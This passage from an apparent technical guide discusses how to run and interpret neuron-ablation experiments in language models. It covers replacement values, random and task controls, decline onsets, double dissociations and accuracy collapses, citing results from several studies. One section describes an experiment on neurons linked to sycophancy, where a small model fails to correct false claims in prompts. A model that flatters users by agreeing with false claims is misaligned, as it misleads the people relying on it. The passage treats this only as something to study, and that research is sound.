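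The mean can also be unnatural. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) shows a neuron in the language model RoBERTa whose activations have two peaks, neither at zero. The mean activation of such a neuron can fall between the peaks. The paper proposes using the most common value instead, on the hypothesis that a neuron stays near a default value until the input contains something relevant to it.

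Even values from real inputs can combine into an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a geometric argument in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, some combination must fall outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Progressive deactivation has the same problem because it combines fixed values for N neurons with natural values for the rest.

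Leaving the natural region does not always matter. If the next weight matrix W maps a shift v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the shift does not affect anything computed from that product. Grant and colleagues call such shifts harmless, and call a shift pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not use. Such a pathway can produce exactly the result the experimenter predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that unless experimenters can tell the two kinds of shift apart, a successful intervention may not support a claim about the model's natural mechanism.

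Control tasks reveal some of this damage. In the example with max(0, 3 − h), the model would fail them along with the target task. They would not reveal the damage if the later neuron's output only made the word "angry" less likely. Repeating the test with a second replacement value might, since a pathway that is active at h = 0 may be inactive at h = 5.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, fixes the activation at the constant a* that minimises g(a), the average loss when the activation is fixed at a. The loss measures how far the model's output moves from that of the intact model.

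No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average than a*. Zero and the mean are particular values of a, so g(0) and g(mean) are at least g(a*). Drawing the value from another input at random averages g over many values of a, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. Since a* carries no information about the input either, any harm these replacements do beyond g(a*) must come from spoofing.

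This extra harm can be large. Li and Janson replaced single attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as values from other, randomly chosen prompts. Most of the harm from setting a typical component to zero therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. The proportions may differ for single neurons, which are much smaller parts of the model.

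The optimal constant has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The best constants also depend on which other neurons are off, so a progressive test would have to refit them at every N. If every example calls for the same answer, a fitted constant can supply that answer itself, which would make an important neuron seem unnecessary. The examples used for fitting should therefore include cases with and without the behaviour.

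An experimenter can apply this argument without fitting constants. If replacing the neurons' activations with zero and with their mean gives different losses, the smaller loss is closer to the harm done by missing information, provided that the mean does not itself produce the behaviour.

### Direct comparisons

In the image classifiers that made deactivation curves popular, fixing feature maps at their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) reported this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, where they switched off growing numbers of feature maps in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A likely reason is that these networks used the ReLU function, which outputs zero for every negative input, so later layers often received zeros even when nothing was switched off.

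Results from transformers mostly point slightly the other way. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switched off five attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points with zeros and 36.3 with means. The gap is smaller than the standard deviations across repetitions, which were 6.8 and 5.9 points. General ability fell by 1.0 point in both cases.

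Pochinkov and colleagues switched off attention neurons at random in steps of 10%. With half of them off in Mistral 7B, replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value did the least damage, followed by the mean and then zero. With 90% off in RoBERTa, zero did the least damage. In an image transformer, the three replacements were indistinguishable.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, mainly use replacement values from contrasting inputs, but also try zeros and means on the same neurons. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

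| What was off | Measure | Zero | Mean | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 attention heads, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K accuracy | 40.6 | 36.3 | – |
| Random half of attention neurons, Mistral 7B | Next-token accuracy | 12.0 | 10.3 | 8.8 (most common value) |
| Top 0.1% of feed-forward neurons, Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy on language tasks | 8.5 | 6.2 | 19.6 (contrasting input) |
| Top 0.1% of feed-forward neurons, Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy on formal reasoning | 6.2 | 8.0 | 32.9 (contrasting input) |

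The contrasting values did two to five times as much damage as the others. Han and colleagues expected this because a contrasting value comes from an input with a different right answer, which makes it "actively misleading". A large drop under this method shows that the neurons can steer the answer, but it overstates how badly the model would do if it merely lacked their information.

The replacement value usually changes the size of an effect more than the conclusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) zeroed the neurons that five models used for six tasks, then repeated the experiments with mean values and reached the same conclusions. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small ranked first for factual recall with zeros, means and swapped values, though the effects differed in size.

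The choice between zeros and means sometimes affects the result. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for backup heads, which take over when other attention heads are off. It ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone. The ranking scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared the two on neurons in reward models, which score the answers of other models, and kept zeros because means gave more variable results.

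For feed-forward neurons, a sensible default is to measure the whole curve twice, once replacing activations with zero, which makes the results comparable with most published work, and once replacing them with each neuron's mean. If the curves differ, a histogram of the top neurons' activations will show whether they are normally zero.

### Which tokens

A neuron has a separate activation at every token. If the experimenter silences it only at the last token, attention layers can still copy its contributions from earlier tokens. A small effect might then mean only that the information reached the last token this way.

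Silencing the neuron at every token avoids this. Feng and colleagues did so both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its reasoning and answer. Silencing the neuron during the prompt is easy to get wrong, because language models save time by storing intermediate results for the prompt and reusing them for each new token. If the intervention starts only when the model begins to write, those stored results still contain the neuron's contribution.

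Restricting the intervention to some tokens can show where the model uses the information. Li and Janson studied how GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They blanked out the subject ("The Eiffel Tower") and then restored the normal output of several neighbouring attention layers at chosen tokens. Restoring layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. At the subject's tokens, layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30 mattered most. A test confined to the last token would miss what the early layers do at the subject.

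The mean also depends on which tokens are averaged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* averages over all tokens in its prompts. If all prompts follow one template, the experimenter can instead compute a separate mean for each position, which keeps the parts of the activation that depend only on position.

### Activations, weights and partial scaling

Morcos and colleagues stress that they changed activations, not weights. For a transformer's feed-forward neuron the two can be equivalent, since setting the neuron's output vector vᵢ to zero removes the term hᵢvᵢ, just as setting its activation hᵢ to zero does. Setting the input weights kᵢ to zero is less reliable, because if the neuron has a bias b, a constant added to its input, its activation becomes f(b), which may not be zero. Many image classifiers also rescale and shift each unit's values after applying the weights, so a unit with zero weights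 can still have a non-zero output.

Editing weights makes it easy to run the modified model in standard software, but the edit affects every token. Changing activations lets the researcher use any replacement value, at whichever tokens they choose.

An experimenter can also switch a neuron partly off, by setting its activation to

αhᵢ + (1 − α)cᵢ,

where α = 1 leaves the neuron intact and α = 0 replaces it fully. Lowering α in steps for a fixed set of neurons shows whether the behaviour weakens gradually or fails suddenly. But partial scaling does not delete information. If a neuron's activations are 4 and 6 and the replacement is 0, halving them gives 2 and 3, which later layers can still tell apart. A behaviour that survives at α = 0.5 may therefore still depend entirely on the neuron.

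### Retraining asks a different question

Some experimenters remove neurons and then train the model further before measuring the skill. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested models with and without this extra training. They removed neurons that seemed to respond to the agent, the one who acts, and tested the models on questions about who did what to whom in a sentence.

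Griffiths and Musolesi zeroed the neurons' weights in four small models of their own, trained each whole model on the task, and then tested it. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two existing families of language models, they first trained only a small output layer on top of the frozen model, then zeroed the neurons and tested again with no further training. They explain that the first procedure tests whether the neurons are necessary for learning the skill, and the second tests whether the neurons are necessary for using it.

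Testing with and without retraining can give different answers. A model may depend on a set of neurons but still be able to learn the task without them, in which case accuracy drops sharply without retraining and hardly at all with it. Retraining also adds noise, because two training runs rarely give the same result. Without retraining, removing the agent neurons lowered the score on agent questions by 9.4 points in GPT-2 small and 0.8 points in GPT-2 medium, averaged over five repetitions, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. With retraining, the score fell by 2.9 points in the smallest of the four models and rose by 14.4 points in the largest. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that the neurons had begun to interfere with the task in the largest model. But each retrained result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the rise.

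Progressive deactivation tests what a trained model uses, so it should not include retraining. Retraining would also require a separate run for every value of N. A test of whether a skill can be relearned should keep the neurons off throughout training, because if the output vectors are only set to zero at the start, training can make them nonzero again.

### Choosing the values of N

The size of the set is usually unknown before the test. Doubling N, the number of neurons switched off, at each step locates the start of a decline to within a factor of two, whether it begins at 10 neurons or at 10,000. For the 350,208 feed-forward neurons of Qwen3-4B, the grid 1, 2, 4, …, 262,144 has 19 values. Equal steps of 100 neurons would need about 3,500 values and still could not show where a decline began within the first 100. Equal steps of 10% would switch off about 35,000 neurons at the first step,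 which could include the whole of a small set.

For larger units, such as attention heads, the first steps matter most. Bair and colleagues switched off five mathematics heads cumulatively, one at a time, in Llama 3.1 8B. The intact model solved 78.5% of the GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell to 50.4% with one head off, then to 47.8%, 44.7%, 38.9% and 30.1%. The first head accounted for more than half of the total loss, which a test with all five off would not have shown.

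Testing only one value of N can also miss an effect, as testing only N = 100 would have done in the legal-reasoning experiments by Onami and colleagues.

A test can also switch off too many neurons at once. When Han and colleagues switched off the top 0.05% of neurons for a task in Qwen2.5-32B, about 900 neurons, tasks of the same kind lost 12.9 times as much accuracy as tasks of other kinds. With the top 5% off, about 88,000 neurons, the ratio was only 2.6. Someone who tested only the larger set would think the top-ranked neurons were much less specialised than they are.

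After a first pass that doubles the number of neurons at each step, it helps to add values around the decline. If accuracy holds at 256 neurons and has collapsed at 512, the experimenter can add 320, 384 and 448. The experimenter should choose these values using the selection data, so that the grid is fixed before the test. Skipping the rest of the grid once the decline has appeared is risky, because performance can recover when later steps also switch off neurons that oppose the behaviour.

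### What a sweep costs

The number of test examples the model has to process is

T × Q × (1 + G × (1 + R)),

where T is the number of tasks, Q the number of questions per task, G the number of non-zero values of N, and R the number of random control sets at each N. The 1 at the start of the bracket is for the intact model. With three tasks, 500 questions each, 15 values of N and five random sets, this comes to 3 × 500 × 91 = 136,500 examples. If the experimenter reads the answer directly from the model's probabilities for the options, each example takes one forward pass. A written answer takes about one pass per token, so answers of 200 tokens would raise the total to about 27 million passes, though each pass after the first is cheaper because the model reuses stored results.

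Finding the neurons can take more computation than testing them. Bair and colleagues measure computation in evaluations, where one evaluation is a run through a set of questions with some attention heads switched off. A greedy search for five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B took 5,120 evaluations, and testing each head once took 1,024. Their method, which switches off random groups of heads and uses regression to estimate how much each head contributes to the drop in performance, needed 100 evaluations for mathematics. A sweep over 15 values of N takes 15 evaluations for each task and each ordering of the neurons.

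Using fewer questions saves compute but makes the curve noisier. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points with 500 questions and 4 points with 100. With only 100 questions, a three-point drop on a control task would be hard to distinguish from no drop. Skipping some values of N where the curve is flat, and keeping the full set of questions at the rest, is often a better way to save compute.

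## Comparing with random neurons and unrelated tasks

A falling accuracy curve is weak evidence that the chosen neurons cause the behaviour unless it comes with two comparisons. The first is to switch off random control sets of the same size, which tests whether any set of that size would have done the same harm. The second is to measure accuracy on control tasks that should not need the chosen neurons, which tests whether losing them damaged the model as a whole.

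Both comparisons are needed. If the chosen neurons help the model read questions of any kind, switching them off does far more harm than switching off random neurons, but the control tasks fail along with the target task. If the target task is more fragile than the control tasks, switching off the chosen neurons harms the target task and spares the controls, but switching off random neurons does the same.

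A test therefore needs four measurements at each N. In these invented examples, the numbers are losses in percentage points:

| | Chosen off, target task | Random off, target task | Chosen off, control task | Random off, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective effect | 30 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Generally important neurons | 30 | 6 | 28 | 5 |
| Fragile target task | 30 | 28 | 4 | 3 |

To combine the four, one can take the extra harm that the chosen neurons do to the target task, compared with random ones, and subtract the extra harm that they do to the control task:

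(chosen, target − random, target) − (chosen, control − random, control).

This gives (30 − 6) − (4 − 2) = 22 points for the selective effect, but only 1 point in each of the other two cases.

### How to draw a random set

Drawing the random set from the whole network is the simplest control but also the weakest, because the neurons being tested usually differ from typical neurons in ways unrelated to the task. The table lists stricter ways to draw the set, with the strictest last.

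| Source of the random neurons | Explanation that the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|
| The whole network | Losing this many neurons is harmful whichever they are |
| Each layer, in the same numbers as the chosen set | The chosen neurons are in layers where any loss is harmful |
| The same layers, among neurons with similar activity | The chosen neurons are unusually active, so losing them removes more |
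| The same layers, among neurons whose activations correlate with those of the chosen ones | Any neurons that respond to the same inputs would do |

The layers that random neurons are drawn from matter because chosen neurons tend to cluster in certain layers. Lin and colleagues looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni that respond to a label such as "happy" in both sound and text. Depending on the emotion, 48% to 73% of the neurons they found were in the last quarter of the layers. A random draw from the whole network would put about 25% there.

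A hypothetical example shows how drawing random neurons from the whole network can exaggerate a result. Suppose that switching off any neuron in the last quarter of the network lowers accuracy by 0.02 points, and switching off any other neuron lowers it by 0.002 points. A random set of 1,000 neurons from the whole network has about 250 late neurons, so switching it off lowers accuracy by about 250 × 0.02 + 750 × 0.002 = 6.5 points. If 700 of the 1,000 chosen neurons are late, switching off a random set matched by layer lowers accuracy by 700 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.002 = 14.6 points. If switching off the chosen neurons lowers accuracy by 16 points, that is more than twice the drop from the unmatched random set, but only slightly more than the drop from the matched one.

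Lin and colleagues repeated their steering test on emotions with random sets matched by layer, and the result hardly changed. Steering the chosen neurons towards an emotion produced that emotion as the answer 17 to 35 percentage points more often than steering matched random sets, and 17 to 38 points more often than steering unmatched ones. They ran this check only for steering, and layer could matter more when neurons are turned off.

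How often neurons are active affects the comparison, because setting a rarely active neuron to zero removes little. In *Soft Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in a Llama model that help it reason correctly. They took the 25% of neurons that were most often active, then kept the fifth of these whose activations rose most when the model answered correctly. Masking these neurons, 5% of the total, cut accuracy from 62.14% to 13.27%, while masking an equal number of random neurons cut it to 41.89%.

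Deactivating the random neurons did about two-fifths as much harm as deactivating the chosen ones, 20 points against 49. Without this comparison, readers might have attributed the whole 49-point drop to the loss of special reasoning neurons. The remaining 29-point gap may still overstate the chosen neurons' importance, because Zhu and colleagues mention no matching for activity. If they drew the random neurons from the whole network, only about a quarter would have come from the most active 25%, whereas all the chosen ones did. A random fifth of those active neurons would have been a fairer control and easy to test. They also report no control task for this experiment, so the chosen neurons may have mattered for producing text of any kind.

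For the strictest control, the experimenter replaces each chosen neuron with one picked at random from the neurons outside the set, in the same layer, whose activations correlate most strongly with its own across many examples. If deactivating the chosen neurons does much more harm than deactivating the replacements, what the chosen neurons respond to cannot fully explain their importance. If the replacements do as much harm, the result is harder to interpret, because they may also belong to the mechanism and the ranking may have missed them. That would count against the claim that the listed neurons are special, but not against the claim that the model needs the information they carry.

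Lin and colleagues compared the chosen set with an equal number of neurons picked for being the most specific to the labels in sound alone, rather than at random. Switching off either set did about the same harm. Between 37% and 74% of the chosen neurons were less specific to the labels in sound than every neuron in the comparison set, so this specificity cannot be all that matters. But many of the other chosen neurons were probably in both sets, which makes the similar harm less surprising.

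Random sets also become less useful for comparison as N grows. Qwen2.5-Omni has 530,432 feed-forward neurons, so any two sets of 500,000 share at least 469,568 of them and must have nearly the same effect. Drawing the random set only from neurons outside the chosen set prevents overlap, but this is impossible once N exceeds half the feed-forward neurons. The comparison is most useful at small values of N, where a selective effect should appear.

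One random set is not enough, since it may include an important neuron by chance. Lin and colleagues drew five sets at each size and plotted the range and median of the results. The number of sets also limits how strong a significance test can be.

### Choosing control tasks

A control task can reveal damage only if the intact model does well on it. Suppose the model scores 27% on questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%. If the model lost the ability entirely, its score would drop by only about two points, and the ability would look intact. A very easy task can also mislead, since the model may keep answering correctly after serious damage.

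The control task should also resemble the target task in everything except the ability in question. If the target task requires a number and the control task a letter, neurons that help the model write numbers will look specific to the target task. Lin and colleagues avoided this by using four tasks with the same format. In each, the model receives an audio clip and answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, so a general failure to process sound or choose a letter should affect all four.

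Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, used ARC, a set of school science questions, as a control task less similar to the main one. They asked language models to rate texts (for toxicity, for example) as a person with given demographic traits would, and compared the ratings with real people's. In Llama 3.2 3B, they masked the neurons with the highest activations while the model wrote its answer.

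Masking ten chosen neurons clearly reduced agreement with the human ratings but left ARC accuracy largely unchanged. Masking ten random neurons had little effect on either. Masking 30 or more neurons, chosen or random, substantially reduced ARC accuracy.

These numbers are per layer, and the model has 28 layers, so "ten neurons" means 280 in total and "30 neurons" means 840, which is still less than 0.4% of its feed-forward neurons. It is surprising that deactivating so few random neurons did so much harm, and the point at which general damage begins probably varies considerably between models. The result at ten neurons per layer also leaves open what the selected neurons do, because Kamruzzaman and colleagues chose them by their activity during the answer. Some may help the model write a rating rather than judge a text. A control task requiring ratings of something unrelated would have separated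 these possibilities.

### Measuring where a decline begins

Comparing whole curves is awkward, so Lin and colleagues reduce each one to its decline onset. This is the smallest N at which accuracy is more than 10% below its starting value and stays there for every larger N tested. The 10% is relative, so a model that starts at 80% has to fall below 72%. Here is an invented curve:

| N | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
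|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 79% | 70% | 78% | 69% | 51% |

The onset is 800. Accuracy is also below 72% at N = 200, but it recovers at 400, so the rule ignores that dip.

An effect counts as selective if the target task's onset comes before that of the control tasks. The onset is only as precise as the spacing of the sizes tested. The 10% threshold also removes a larger share of the accuracy above guessing when a task's starting accuracy is lower. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, a model that starts at 90% reaches the threshold after losing 9 of its 65 points above guessing, while one that starts at 35% reaches it after losing 3.5 of its 10.

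### The audio-language study

Lin and colleagues published the fullest test of this kind in October 2026. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, three models that take both sound and text. The models had to recognise animal sounds (nine labels), emotions (five), the speaker's gender (two) and the spoken language (eight), with 500 clips for each task.

They chose the neurons and tested them as follows:

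1. For each label, such as "angry", they averaged every neuron's activation over clips with that label, and separately over five written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry."
2. From each average they subtracted the neuron's mean over the task's other labels. This lowers the score of neurons that are active for everything.
3. They took the k highest-scoring neurons for sound and the k highest for text, and kept those on both lists.
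4. They combined the sets for all labels of a task into one set of N neurons.
5. They set these neurons to zero at every token and measured accuracy on the task and on the other three, which served as controls.

They used 20% of the clips to choose the neurons and the rest to measure the effect. They repeated the test for 14 values of k, from 25 to 256,000, which gave sets of 2 to about 500,000 neurons.

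They also resampled the test clips 2,000 times to check how much the result depended on the particular clips. Each time, they drew clips at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recomputed the onsets. The last column of the table shows how often the target task still declined first.

| Task | Model | Target onset (N) | Control onset (N) | Target first in resamples |
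|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sound | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,745 | 36,014 | 100% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 984 | 123,275 | 100% |
| | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 5,973 | 5,973 | 25% |
| Emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,618 | 71,812 | 100% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 5,862 | 180,203 | 100% |
| | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 10,336 | 26,763 | 90% |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,255 | 264,115 | 100% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 74,073 | 251,664 | 39% |
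| | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 317 | 93,948 | 100% |
| Language | Qwen2.5-Omni | 3,817 | 107,461 | 100% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 19,538 | 102,782 | 100% |
| | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 5,430 | 5,430 | 3% |

Ten of the 12 cases were selective. In the other two, both in DeSTA2.5-Audio, the target and control tasks declined at the same step. In all three models, random sets of neurons had to be much larger than the chosen sets before accuracy on the emotion task declined.

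For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, the control onset is 44 times the target onset. An onset is only the point where a curve crosses a threshold, so this ratio does not mean that turning off the neurons did 44 times as much harm to emotion recognition as to the control tasks. Turning off 1,618 of the chosen neurons reduced emotion accuracy by 13.0% of its original value. At that size and the neighbouring ones on either side, accuracy on the control tasks fell by 3.7% to 7.4%, and turning off random neurons reduced emotion accuracy by 2.2% to 3.9%. The effect is therefore selective, but much less so than the onsets suggest. Some of the chosen neurons probably help with recognising sounds in general.

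The control onset also comes from the average of three tasks. If one control task lost 24% of its accuracy and the other two lost nothing, the average would fall by about 8%, which the rule would not count as a decline. A separate curve for each control task would show whether this happened.

The resampling shows that a conclusion can be reliable even when the onset is uncertain. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, the target onset fell between 133 and 5,996 in 95% of the resamples, but the control onset was never close to it. For gender in Audio Flamingo 3, the target and control ranges overlap almost completely, and the target task declined first in only 39% of resamples. Accuracy had fallen by 6.2 points at the target onset. This was more than 10% of the starting value, so the intact model must have scored below 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A few clips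 can therefore change where the onset falls. This case is weak evidence of a selective effect, even though it counts among the ten.

Control tasks do not rule out the possibility that the neurons helped the model understand a question about emotion, because they were off while it read the question as well as while it processed the clip. Lin and colleagues repeated the emotion test in Qwen2.5-Omni with the neurons off only at the audio tokens. The target onset rose from 1,618 to 12,804 neurons, and the control onset rose from 71,812 to 189,409. The effect was still selective, but it took about eight times as many neurons, so much of the original effect depended on tokens outside the clip.

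Lin and colleagues also tested whether the neurons respond to the word "angry" rather than to anger. They rewrote the descriptions with synonyms such as "furious" and chose the neurons again. The new sets shared many neurons with the old ones, and deactivating them lowered accuracy nearly as much, by 11.2% instead of 13.0% at the same k. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on the particular words.

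### When every task needs the neurons

Some abilities are so basic that every control task needs them. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *The LLM Language Network* when they looked for units that serve language. They borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units whose activation was most reliably higher for the sentences. Their units are coordinates of the vector that each transformer block passes to the next, rather than feed-forward neurons. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 131,072 such units.

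They switched off the language units, between 0.125% and 1% of all units, in ten models and compared the effect with that of switching off three random sets of the remaining units. The tests covered grammar and general language understanding. Switching off even 0.125%, or about 164 units in a model with 131,000, caused a large drop of 0.8 standard deviations, against 0.1 for random units. With a random 1% of units off, four of five models still completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and the fifth came close. With the language units off, all five produced gibberish.

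The comparison with random units is convincing within its limits, although AlKhamissi and colleagues matched the sets only in number. Unrelated tasks are harder to use as controls. People with damage to the language areas of the brain can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. But a language model receives arithmetic problems as text, so a model that can no longer process sentences fails those too. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate language from other abilities in these models. Their experiment shows that the units matter much more than random ones, but it doesn't show that they serve only language.

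They also looked for units that serve demanding reasoning and units that serve reasoning about beliefs. For demanding reasoning, they contrasted hard with easy arithmetic and expected deactivating the selected units to reduce performance most on hard mathematics questions. Three of ten models showed this pattern. For beliefs, they contrasted stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph, and found specialised units in four of ten models. They tested only the top 1% of units on one benchmark for each ability, so they may have missed smaller or larger sets in the other models.

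### Double dissociation

Suppose deactivating set A harms task A but spares task B. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. Set A may be specific to task A, but both tasks may instead depend on the same general resource, with task A needing more of it. If task A fails after losing 10% of the resource and task B only after losing 40%, then any neurons that supply 20% of it will look specific to task A.

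In a double dissociation, deactivating set A harms task A but spares task B, and deactivating set B harms task B but spares task A. The general resource cannot explain this result, because any loss large enough to make task B fail would also make task A fail. Each set is also a control for the other. Both contain neurons ranked as important, so this comparison is usually stricter than one with random neurons.

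The experimenter should show both halves of the result at the same N, or at least a similar one. If set A has 500 neurons and set B has 50,000, turning off set B may do so much damage that the tasks fail in a different order. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the emotion and language sets of Lin and colleagues come close to this condition. Their target onsets are 1,618 and 3,817 neurons, and in both cases average performance on the control tasks holds up until far more neurons are off.

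Han and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with 46 tasks and six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language (mostly grammar), formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning, and social reasoning. For each task, they found the top 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations while the model worked on each of the other tasks, which gave 46 × 45 = 2,070 pairs.

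They never tested a task's neurons on the task used to select them, since an effect there would be trivial. If the neurons for addition also matter for multiplication but not for judging whether an object floats, the ranking reflects something more general than the wording of the addition problems. Deactivating the neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points when the tested task was in the same domain as the task used to select them, and by 2.5 points when it was in a different domain.

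| Domain of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points is raised by formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. Han and colleagues took the replacement values from contrasting inputs but found a similar pattern with zeros and means, so the choice of value cannot easily explain why deactivating neurons from one domain has little effect on the others.

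The models' written answers show the double dissociation more directly. Disrupting language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the models' ability to reason largely intact. Disrupting physical-reasoning neurons led the models to wrong conclusions, which they still expressed in well-formed sentences.

This result does not necessarily conflict with AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that a model without its language units can do nothing, because the two teams chose different neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted sentences with made-up words, which can select anything a model needs to process a sentence. Han and colleagues contrasted pairs of sentences such as "The key is" and "The keys are", which mostly selects neurons that handle a particular point of grammar. Han and colleagues also took their replacement values from well-formed sentences, so they disrupted grammatical details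 without removing the model's ability to read. They therefore separated reasoning mainly from grammar and word form, not from language comprehension as a whole.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings, so the neurons might respond to the topic rather than contribute to the reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. Its top neurons for language differed from those for the other domains, but the three kinds of reasoning did not have distinct sets of top neurons. Differences in topic alone would have produced distinct sets, so this is evidence against the vocabulary explanation. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other models and may represent topics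 less distinctly.

Two tasks that show a double dissociation may still both depend on a third set of neurons. Neither ranking may have put these neurons near the top, perhaps because they behave the same way on all the inputs that the experimenter contrasted. The separation can also be imperfect. Disrupting the physical-reasoning neurons lowered performance in the other domains by 4.1 points, about a quarter of the loss within physical reasoning, so these neurons are only partly specialised.

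## Reading an accuracy collapse

Deactivating enough neurons always makes accuracy collapse, because a model with nearly all its neurons off cannot do any task. The evidence about whether a particular set of neurons causes a behaviour therefore comes from how many neurons are off when accuracy collapses and what the model can still do at that point.

### What the shape of a curve can show

Some accuracy curves fall gradually, some are S-shaped (flat, then steep, then flat again), and some fall suddenly. The shape depends partly on the test questions, so a sudden fall does not by itself show that the neurons work as a unit.

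Suppose that on each question the right answer has a certain lead over the best wrong one, and that switching off any neuron reduces this lead by 1. The model answers correctly until the lead is gone and guesses after that. The neurons are all alike and their effects simply add up, yet different questions give different curves:

| Leads on the test questions | Accuracy curve |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | Gradual: a straight line down to chance at N = 100 |
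| Mostly near 50, a few much smaller or larger | S-shaped, steepest near N = 50 |
| All exactly 50 | Sudden: unchanged up to N = 49, at chance from N = 50 |

The experimenter can separate the two influences by plotting the average lead, or the average log-probability of the right answer, next to the accuracy. In this example, the average lead falls in a straight line in all three cases until guessing begins. If the lead itself drops suddenly, the cause is inside the network. Either a few neurons matter far more than the rest, or several can substitute for one another until the last of them is deactivated, as in the OR pair.

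The horizontal axis can also make a steady decline look like a sudden fall. If accuracy drops by one point for every 100 neurons, a grid that doubles N at each step gives losses of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 points. When the plot spaces these steps equally, the curve looks flat at first and then steep.

A curve may look like a staircase when there are few questions and few neurons. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, 16 prompts that each contained a false claim. They counted how often the model corrected the claim as they switched off the neurons they had linked to sycophancy.

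| Neurons off | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts corrected, of 16 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Two neurons account for nine of the ten lost corrections. The first two neurons on the list also interact. Switching them off separately removed one and two corrections, but switching both off removed five.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test five times on random halves of the prompts, and accuracy dropped at the second neuron each time. But the accuracy levels don't match the original test. If the intact model corrects 14 of the 16 prompts, any eight of them must include at least six that it corrects, yet it averaged 5.6 in the repeats. The two measurements must have been made differently, so the position of the steps is more trustworthy than their height.

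### Three neurons in a model of 70 billion parameters

The most extreme collapses so far come from Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used a two-stage search on 21 language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to find the smallest set of neurons whose loss would break each model.

In the first stage, they gave the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and recorded the activation of every neuron s. They then added random noise to the vectors that represent the passage and recorded the activations again, K = 100 times in all. A neuron's score is the average size of the change:

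Imp(s) = (1/K) · Σ |A(s) − Aₖ(s)|,

where A(s) is the activation without noise and Aₖ(s) is the activation in the k-th noisy run. In the second stage, they set neurons to zero from the top of this ranking, adding one at a time, until the model's perplexity on the passage was at least ten times its original value.

The search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. The table gives a selection, with perplexity measured on a larger collection of Wikipedia text.

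| Model | Neurons off | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁰ times |
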